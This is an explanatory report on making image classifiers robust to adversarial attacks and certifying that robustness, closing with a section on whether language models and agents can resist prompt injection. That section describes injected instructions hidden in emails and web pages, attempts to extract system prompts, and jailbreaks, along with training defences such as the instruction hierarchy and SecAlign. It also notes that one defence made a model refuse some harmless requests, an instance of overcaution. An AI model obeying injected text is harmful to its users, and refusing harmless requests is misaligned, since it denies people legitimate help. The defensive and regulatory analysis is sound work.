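The activation function, the simple non-linear step after each weighted sum, has made a bigger difference in some experiments. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its graph has a sharp corner. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie et al., 2020) argues that this corner makes adversarial training less effective because it worsens the gradients, which are used to choose the direction of each adjustment. Replacing ReLU with a smooth curve raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, from 33.0 to 42.3 percent on ImageNet. Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.9 points.

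*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an add-on that rescales the signals inside a network. The add-on improved accuracy on adversarial images across several networks, datasets and training methods, but modestly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

Normalisation layers rescale the values that pass through a network. The usual kind, batch normalisation, uses averages over a group of images. When the group mixes clean and attacked images, those averages suit neither kind well. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers on ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose from 13.57 to 23.56 percent, and clean accuracy from 59.28 to 74.06 percent. These are large gains, but the training used mixed groups. A developer can avoid the mixture without changing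 the architecture by training only on attacked images, as Madry and colleagues did.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, so its early layers respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from distant patches. A rule that named an architecture would probably have to require one of these families or allow both.

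An early study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), found that transformers withstood attacks better than convolutional networks. But some of its tests let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. In one test, the accuracy of a transformer called ViT-S/16 fell from 77.6 percent to 1.0 percent at the largest change allowed.

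Transformers' advantage over convolutional networks mostly disappeared in fairer comparisons. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, who trained both under the same settings and found that transformers are not inherently more robust. At first their ResNet-50 trailed a transformer of similar size by about nine points under AutoAttack. It caught up when they replaced ReLU with the smooth activation function the transformer already used.

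Liu and colleagues trained both transformers and convolutional networks for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Croce and colleagues report that on ImageNet, the transformer Swin-B had an accuracy of 56.16 percent under attack, compared with 55.82 percent for the convolutional ConvNeXt-B. The larger version of the transformer also beat its convolutional counterpart, by 1.08 points.

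Training can change a single architecture's score by much more than that. A Swin-B that another team trained differently scores 38.30 percent on the same list, almost 18 points below the one from Liu and colleagues. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found a similar gap on a sample of 1,000 images, where two Swin-B networks, each with 87.8 million parameters, scored 38.8 and 53.1 percent.

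The training method can also change the gap between architectures. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), Swin-B led a plainer transformer, ViT-B, by 9.1 points on ImageNet under the standard training recipe. An improved recipe raised ViT-B's score by 5.8 points and Swin-B's by 0.7, which cut the lead to 4.0.

Recent results conflict on whether convolutional networks or transformers are harder to fool. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters on six small datasets, using two training objectives and three ways of adapting the networks. Convolutional networks often did best. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) also found that the transformer ViT-B/16 did much worse than convolutional networks under every training method it tried. Its absolute figures need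 checking, because it reports almost 70 percent for an older network, DenseNet-121, which is close to the leaderboard's best. But Wang and colleagues set their ImageNet record with a transformer. The amount of training data may explain much of the conflict, since transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more examples.

The best architecture also depends on the attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* modified both kinds of network by replacing the single step that cuts the image into patches with several small convolutions. The modified ConvNeXt was the most robust under the maximum-norm budget used in training, but the modified transformer was the most robust under budgets not used in training, such as limits on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Regulators would therefore have chosen a different architecture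 depending on which of these budgets they tested.

### What data and compute add

The WideResNet-34-10 trained with Madry and colleagues' method scores 44.04 percent on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. By 2022, another team had reached 58.04 percent with the same architecture and no extra data, so better training methods alone added 14 points. Extra data has a similar effect in the larger WideResNet-70-16. It scored 57.14 percent in 2020 without extra images and 70.69 percent in 2023 with 50 million synthetic ones, though the training methods had also improved.

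Even the number of attack steps used in training can change which network looks better. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of a transformer called XCiT. With one attack step per image, the largest scored 43.78 percent on ImageNet, below the middle one's 45.24 percent. With two steps, the largest scored 47.60 percent, the highest of the three.

Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, amount of data and quality of synthetic images. They used the results to better divide computing power between a larger network and more training. Their best model, trained with 300 million synthetic images, still leads the leaderboard. But their formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and then level off at about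 90 percent, and they judged it impractical to far exceed their record by scaling alone.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why robust networks may need to be large. It studies smooth networks, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. This multiple is called the Lipschitz constant. If it is small, a slight change to a picture cannot change the scores much.

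Suppose there are n training examples with d values each, and the labels contain some random noise. On data that spreads out evenly over many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. A single function with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 therefore has only a tiny chance, roughly e^(−nd), of matching the noise in all n labels. A family of networks with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to match the noise, p has to be about n × d. More generally, leaving out constants and logarithms, a network that fits such data more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least

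√(n × d / p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so n × d is 153.6 million. Memorising the labels takes roughly 50,000 parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about 3,072 times as many. A network with 1.5 million parameters that fit the labels would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10.

The law gives a necessary condition for fitting noisy data smoothly, but a large network can still be far from smooth. Requiring every CIFAR-10 classifier to have at least 154 million parameters would therefore not ensure robustness. The two WideResNet-70-16 models that scored 57.14 and 70.69 percent both have about 267 million parameters, well above that threshold. The PreActResNet-18 in the table has only 11 million and still beats the weaker of the two, because it was trained on 100 million extra images. The law also does not apply to a network that does not fit the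 noise in its training labels.

The formula would also encourage companies to train on fewer images, because the required number of parameters rises with n, the number of training images. That would be the cheapest way to comply, but it would probably make their classifiers easier to fool. For the 300 million synthetic images behind the CIFAR-10 record, the formula would require at least about 922 billion parameters, while the record model has about 366 million. Bubeck and Sellke also noted that real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixel count suggests. That would lower the true threshold, but regulators have no agreed method for measuring by how much.

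### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Defended classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than classifiers trained normally. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 defended models with published results for the same or a similar architecture trained normally. The defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 if only exact architecture matches count. Only two defended models were more accurate than their normally trained counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

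Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial task. In one version of the task, a classifier has one strong clue to the correct label, which is right 95 percent of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue leans towards the correct answer by 0.03, while random noise typically moves it by 1. Averaging the weak clues reduces the noise to 0.01, so their average gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 reverses the lean and makes the average wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. The proof implies that, with these numbers, any classifier that is at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs gets at most 19 percent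 right under attack.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), introduced TRADES, a training method that lets developers adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It adds two penalties, one for wrong labels on clean images and one for predictions that change under attack. A number called β sets the weight of the second. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, their WideResNet-34-10 has 2.2 points less clean accuracy than Madry and colleagues' model and 9.0 points more robust accuracy, though at a slightly smaller attack budget.

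Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image sets do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They found that the closest two pictures of different classes in CIFAR-10 differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while the usual attack budget is 0.031. An attacker therefore cannot turn one of these pictures into the other, and a classifier that is both accurate and robust on them must exist. They attributed the trade-off to current training methods, which either produce functions that are not smooth enough or generalise poorly to new images.

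This argument shows that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can find it from 50,000 examples. The distances between sampled pictures also don't establish what the images between them show. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 percent, because some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. If so, part of the accuracy lost at 8/255 is due to the size of the permitted change, and a regulator would reduce that loss by setting a smaller limit.

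The conflict between clean and robust accuracy may also be weaker at some settings and in some systems. *RobustART* (2021) found that very mild adversarial training, with a budget of 0.5/255, improved the clean accuracy of transformers but reduced that of convolutional networks. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, reaches 95.19 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71 percent under attack. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than that of the plain WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, and its robust accuracy is about one point lower.

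Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse at handling natural image damage such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinarily trained network got 74.4 percent right, and three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but a maker of outdoor cameras who used it to guard against an attack that nobody has tried on its product could cause more errors in fog every autumn.

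### What a regulator could prescribe

A regulator has little basis for naming an approved architecture. If a rule required Swin-B for large photographs, both the version that scores 38 percent under attack and the one that scores 56 percent would comply. The regulator could still issue guidance that recommends features with good experimental support, such as smooth activation functions, and ask providers that omit them to explain why.

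The evidence for adversarial training is much stronger, since it underlies the leading results on both leaderboards. A regulator could require it, or an alternative that performs at least as well in the same test, for classifiers that could realistically be attacked through small pixel changes. This would be a rule about training, and companies would have to pay for extra computing power and accept some loss of accuracy. Bunzel's comparison suggests it would also be useful to make providers publish the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained version beside the product's figures. A hospital could then see how many extra diagnostic errors it would have to accept for the protection.

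Regulators could also set a numerical minimum for robust accuracy, but they could not take the number from the leaderboards, because those scores come from tests on images of household objects and animals under one kind of perturbation budget. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models are tested against several kinds of attack. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics poorly predict real-world performance under attack. A regulator of medical scanners would therefore need its own test images, a budget based on what an attacker could change in a scan, and separate tests for ordinary faults such as a badly adjusted machine.

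## Can a network be built with a provable guarantee?

A network can be built with a provable guarantee, but so far only against small changes to an image, and with considerably lower accuracy. The guarantee is called certified robustness, and each image needs its own proof. LipNeXt, a network built for such proofs, labels 92.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and has a proof for 81.7 percent (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, *LipNeXt*, 2026). On ImageNet, the figures are 57.0 and 41.2 percent. Both sets of proofs cover changes with a straight-line length of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

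### Layers that never amplify a change

The method closest to an architectural requirement is to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, which keeps the network's Lipschitz constant small. If the constant is 1, two pictures 0.1 apart get lists of scores at most 0.1 apart.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, explains that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the constant for the whole network. If each of 20 layers can triple the distance between two inputs, that bound is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The true constant may be far lower, but it is hard to calculate. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network.

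A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W can stretch some directions more than others, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch. If W is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix, the layer only rotates or mirrors its input, so it preserves every distance. The ReLU activation function never increases a distance either.

Ordinary training would soon push the weights away from orthogonality. Developers can add a penalty that pulls them back, but the weights are then only approximately orthogonal, so the limit of 1 is no longer strict. A stricter method trains a table θ and calculates the weights as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal whatever values θ takes. For a two-by-two table, this formula always gives a rotation, and training only adjusts the angle. Hu and colleagues instead changed the training algorithm so that each step stays within the set of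 orthogonal tables.

### Turning a margin into a certificate

Once the constant is known, the guarantee follows from the margin M, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Suppose an attacker changes the picture by a length r. In a network with a constant of 1, the list of scores moves by at most r. If the top score falls by a and the runner-up rises by b, then a² + b² can be at most r². The label changes only if a + b reaches M. The attacker gets there with the least movement by splitting the work equally, with a = b = M/2, which requires r² to be at least M²/2. Any smaller change leaves the label as it was, so the certified radius is

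radius = M / √2

For a margin of 0.5, the smallest change that produces a tie lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up by 0.25. The size of this change is √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354, which is the radius for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a margin of M and a Lipschitz constant of L, the radius is M / (L√2). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning (2026)*, a review, gives a version for other ways of measuring distance.

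On a CIFAR-10 picture, an attacker limited to a change of total length 0.354 could alter one value by 90 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 1.6 steps each. The certificate covers both attacks and any other change within that limit. It takes almost no extra computation, because the network already produces the scores when it labels the picture.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change, is also known. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a constrained network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no smaller change to the image could alter its classification.

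This dependence on the margin creates a loophole in the design standard sketched earlier, which required road-sign classifiers to consist only of layers whose output never changes by more than their input. A manufacturer could take an ordinary feed-forward ReLU network, divide each layer's weights by that layer's largest stretch, and scale the constants added to each sum to match. Every layer would then comply, but the network would be just as easy to fool, because all the final scores would shrink by the same factor and the labels would stay the same. The margins and the certificates would shrink to almost nothing. The rule would therefore also have to require a minimum certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certificate of at least a stated radius.

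To reach useful radii, developers train the network to score the correct class well above the others. One common training loss stays above zero until the correct score leads by √2 times the desired radius. Some developers also add an "abstain" output that gets the highest score whenever the lead is too small. A product could then send those images to a person.

The method excludes standard transformers because their attention mechanism multiplies parts of the input by each other, and such products have no fixed limit on amplification. The slope of x², for example, keeps growing as x grows. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt replaces attention with a step that moves some of its internal signals one position sideways, which preserves distances. A legal limit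 on amplification in every layer would rule out the transformer that holds the ImageNet record under attack, along with nearly all current language models.

### Carrying ranges through the network

Another way to get a proof is to compute a range for each neuron instead of a single number. In interval bound propagation, as defined in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training (2026)*, the range is centred on the neuron's ordinary weighted sum and extends in each direction by the attack budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

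Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and let an attacker move each by up to 0.1. One neuron adds the inputs and the other subtracts x₂ from x₁. Suppose the correct label leads its rival by the first neuron minus the second minus 0.45, which is 0.35 before the attack. The ranges are

- first neuron, x₁ + x₂: 1.0 ± 0.2, or 0.8 to 1.2
- second neuron, x₁ − x₂: 0.2 ± 0.2, or 0 to 0.4
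- lead of the correct label: at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05

ReLU changes nothing here because neither range goes below zero. The lower limit for the lead is negative, so the method gives no proof. But no attack can succeed, because the lead equals 2x₂ − 0.45, which cannot fall below 0.15. The calculated limit is too low because it combines the lowest value of the first neuron, which needs x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest value of the second, which needs x₁ to be 0.7, and x₁ cannot be both at once. With a budget of 0.05, the same method gives a lead of at least 0.15, so the proof succeeds.

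This slack builds up from layer to layer, so interval bounds rarely prove anything useful about an ordinary deep network. Developers can include the bounds in the training error, which trains the network to produce narrower ranges. *CTBENCH (2024)*, a comparison of such training methods, found that the choice of a quick bounding method still significantly affects how many images get a proof.

### Searching for a proof after training

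A verifier is a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample once the network is finished. In the example above, it could split the range of x₁ at 0.6 and recalculate the intervals for each half. The lead is then at least 0.05 in both halves, which completes the proof. Verifiers can also carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, so that x₁ cancels out without splitting.

Photographs have far too many inputs to split this way. Verifiers instead split on neurons, because a ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once each neuron's case is fixed, the network is a linear function. With 300 undecided neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one, so a good verifier uses bounds to settle most neurons or rule out whole groups of combinations early.

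No known method avoids this growth in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues explain. Nobody has found an algorithm that stays fast on all large cases of any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One such problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Researchers can build a network that has a counterexample exactly when the conditions can be satisfied, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

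The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so verifiers can still succeed on particular networks. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests how well they do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The tool α,β-CROWN won in both years.

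The networks set in 2026 ranged from small test networks with about 100 parameters to VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million. The upper figure overstates what the field can do, because some of the 18 VGGNet-16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel, and a tool may run out of time on any task. Most of the image classifiers had fewer than 10 million parameters. The two vision transformers for classification had under 80,000, less than a thousandth of the 87.8 million in Swin-B. The permitted change for these two was only 1/255. The three traffic-sign classifiers had between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to +1 and −1 to save computing power.

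Computing time affects the result even with small networks. Ladner and colleagues report tests of six image classifiers that developers had trained to be easy to verify. A verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 proofs and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. Those 2,994 took about 35 days of computing. One wide network had a certified accuracy of 60.28 percent, with another 14.33 percent of the images undecided. A company that allowed more time for each proof could therefore report a higher figure for the same network.

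### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any constraint on the network's structure. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, lets the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. If σ is the typical size of the noise per value, p_A the share of votes for the winning label and p_B the share for the runner-up, the certified radius is

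R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 90 percent gives 1.28, and 10 percent gives −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90 to 10, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A vote of 99 to 1 raises it to 1.16.

The guarantee works because changing the picture by a length r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. When the change is small, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so only a limited share of votes can switch. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz guarantee, since each converted vote share can change by at most r/σ. More noise increases the radius for a given vote but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

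Developers often clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. *Beyond Classification (2025)* describes a pipeline in which an image generator removes the noise and an off-the-shelf model processes the result. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (2025)* uses a pretrained classifier that correctly labels 88.6 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. A company could therefore apply this method to a model bought from someone else. Doing so would count toward compliance under a rule on certified accuracy, but not under a rule on layers.

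The software can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate may be wrong. Hu and colleagues write that smoothing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1 percent, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. They also estimate that smoothing requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image. At 10,000 runs per picture, a car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need 300,000 runs a second. The amount of computation might be acceptable for a hospital that can wait a minute for a scan result.

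### Rounding errors and faulty certifiers

The proofs describe exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World (2025)* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In the usual 64-bit format, a computer that calculates this from left to right can return 0 because it has no room to store the extra 1, but it returns 1 if it does the subtraction first. A network adds up thousands of products per neuron, and the order of addition depends on the chip and the software. *TAO (2025)* notes that results can even vary on a single system because of how it schedules the work.

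Floating-point errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can search for cases where they matter. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a trained network that disproved the robustness claims of a complete verifier, which is supposed to settle every case. They also built networks to make another kind of verifier give wrong results. A manufacturer could do the same to obtain a pass it hadn't earned.

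The VNN-COMP organisers have changed their rules to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to respect the input limits exactly. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample if the network's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

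Certifiers can also contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits as safe up to a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method of calculating a layer's largest stretch approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, the Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius is too large.

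Engineers can avoid this error with a method that approaches the value from above. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, also allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that its proofs hold under computer arithmetic on ordinary processors. A certificate for a product should therefore name the chip, number format and software it covers, and a company that later moves the network to a cheaper chip may need a new certificate.

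### How much accuracy can be proved

The table compares the certified figures from Hu and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues with the RobustBench results for networks that researchers have attacked but not certified. "Per value" means every pixel value may change by the stated amount, and "length" means the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures.

| Images | Permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under the permitted change | Evidence |
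|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 83.54% | 66.04% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 57.19% | 35.49% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.68% | 73.71% | attacks |
| CIFAR-10 | length 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | length 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | proof |
| ImageNet | length 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | proof |
| ImageNet | length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | proof |
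| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.62% | 59.68% | attacks |

Only the two CIFAR-10 rows at 8/255 are directly comparable. The certified network is 38 points worse under the permitted change and 36 points worse on unaltered pictures. Part of the gap comes from size and data, since the uncertified record holder is a much larger network trained on 300 million synthetic images. The two kinds of evidence also err in opposite directions, because attacks may miss an adversarial example and overstate a network's robustness, while a verifier may miss a proof and understate it.

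The ImageNet figures are further apart than they look. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by about two-thirds of 1/255. A certificate would need a radius of about 6 to cover every change of up to 4/255 per value. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification (2026)*, Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing achieve the best results for changes measured by length. A regulator who set a limit per value would therefore require a guarantee that these methods prove only indirectly.

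More data and larger networks help, as they do for networks without certificates. On CIFAR-10 at a length of 0.14, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 73.2 percent without synthetic images and 79.2 percent with them. Doubling the network's size as well raised this to the 81.7 percent in the table. On ImageNet, the best LipNeXt has two billion parameters and beats an earlier network with 86 million by only half a point, 41.2 to 40.7 percent, though the smaller network also had synthetic training images.

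How the layers are constrained matters less. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier constructions trained with synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and their certified accuracies at a perturbation size of 0.14 all lie between 76.4 and 78.3 percent. If a regulator wanted to prescribe a bound on amplification, it would have little reason to favour one construction over another.

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved may also help it handle common kinds of image damage. *CTBENCH* tested networks on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures and found that those trained this way did better than ordinarily trained ones. The maker of an outdoor camera would still want to test fog separately, because some adversarially trained networks handled it badly.

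### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same under small changes to the input, which is useful only if the prediction was right. If a classifier confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the wrong prediction gets a large certified radius because its margin is wide. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct predictions, but that requires true labels, which people have supplied for test images and not for the signs a car encounters on the road.

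Stickers change an image by far more than the certified distances. The one-percent sticker described earlier makes a change of length 39, compared with a certified radius of 1 or less. A slight turn of the camera can also change many pixels. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movement, but only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Verifiers can also handle other realistic changes if someone first trains an image generator to produce them, but the proof then covers only the pictures that this generator can make.

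The method fits language poorly because a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, though Brau and colleagues mention a certificate based on the number of edits to the input text. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses sentences people might send to a chatbot, such as questions about whether it is a robot. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Rewordings that fall outside the box have no guarantee, and nobody verifies the large model.

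### Proofs in aviation

Aviation has gone furthest in testing formal proofs, partly because some of its networks have very few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. With so few inputs, engineers can check a rule for a whole range of encounters at once, not just for small changes to recorded cases. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, now allows 116 seconds for each.

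Such checks have found real faults. Slides by Cofer (2023) describe the verification of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away when another flew dangerously close in the same direction. But the verifier found cases in which the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. This fault could occur without an attacker, and test flights in a simulator might have missed it.

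EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report in April 2023 on how such proofs could help applicants meet EASA's objectives for the stability of trained models. A second EASA project used drone collision avoidance, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection for maintenance as test cases. EASA says the results will support its rulemaking on AI. These are research projects, and they do not show that an aircraft has been approved based on such a proof.

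Collins has also contributed networks with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters to VNN-COMP. They estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Engineers want to prove that a disturbed sensor reading changes the estimate only slightly, and that the estimate moves in the right direction as readings get worse. Urban's talk at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, applies similar methods to networks that predict an aircraft's stopping distance. In all these cases the inputs are measurements with known units, so an engineer can say which errors are realistic and set the budget accordingly.

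## Can a language model or agent be built to resist malicious text?

Nobody has yet built a language model that reliably ignores malicious text. Engineers have had more success with the software around the model. They can build an agent so that text from a stranger cannot add an action to its plan. That guarantee covers only the agent's actions, and building the agent this way usually makes it less useful.

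### One stream of tokens

The proofs for image classifiers cover every picture within a small distance of the original, but no such distance separates safe text from harmful text. "Forward this invoice to accounts" is a normal request when the user types it and an attack when a stranger hides it in an email, even though the wording is identical.

An ordinary language model cannot reliably treat instructions differently from text it should use only as information. Before a chatbot answers, its software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark where each message begins. The network processes these markers as input like any other token, and learns in training how much weight to give them. Nothing in its structure forces it to follow instructions after one marker and use the text after another only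 as information.

Security engineers often compare this weakness to SQL injection, the database attack in which someone types a command into a field meant for a surname. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the program's own command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command, whatever it contains.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that a language model has no separate place for data because it only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security,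 a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. David C recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what the whole system can do. He writes that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

SQL injection became rare only after about a decade of breaches. Lawmakers could have tried to speed this up by requiring parameterised queries, which were known to work. They can't do the same for language models today, because no part of a model is known to stop malicious text as reliably.

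### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from tools such as web search last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse an order to sell a car for one dollar.

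The OpenAI researchers used two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never received the lower-level ones. They used another model to write injections for web pages and rewarded it whenever one worked.

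With this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63 percent. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 percent, even though the training examples contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues simplified the task by treating every instruction on a web page as an attack. That rule suits a program that summarises news, but not an assistant whose user wants it to follow the instructions in a landlord's letter.

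OpenAI was still working on the ranking two years later. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and generated new attacks during training, a method similar to adversarial training for image classifiers. The model's average score for following the ranking rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent across 16 benchmarks, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. It also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks.

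Two academic methods concentrate on the line between instructions and data. StruQ gives untrusted text its own message type, so that the developer's software, and not the wording of the text, determines where data begins and ends. SecAlign then trains the model to respect that boundary. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, explain it with a model that has to give a recipe for a dish. The data reads "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is a history of yoga. Training lowers this loss:

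loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p_good / q_good) − log(p_bad / q_bad) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, q is that probability before training, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, p equals q and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

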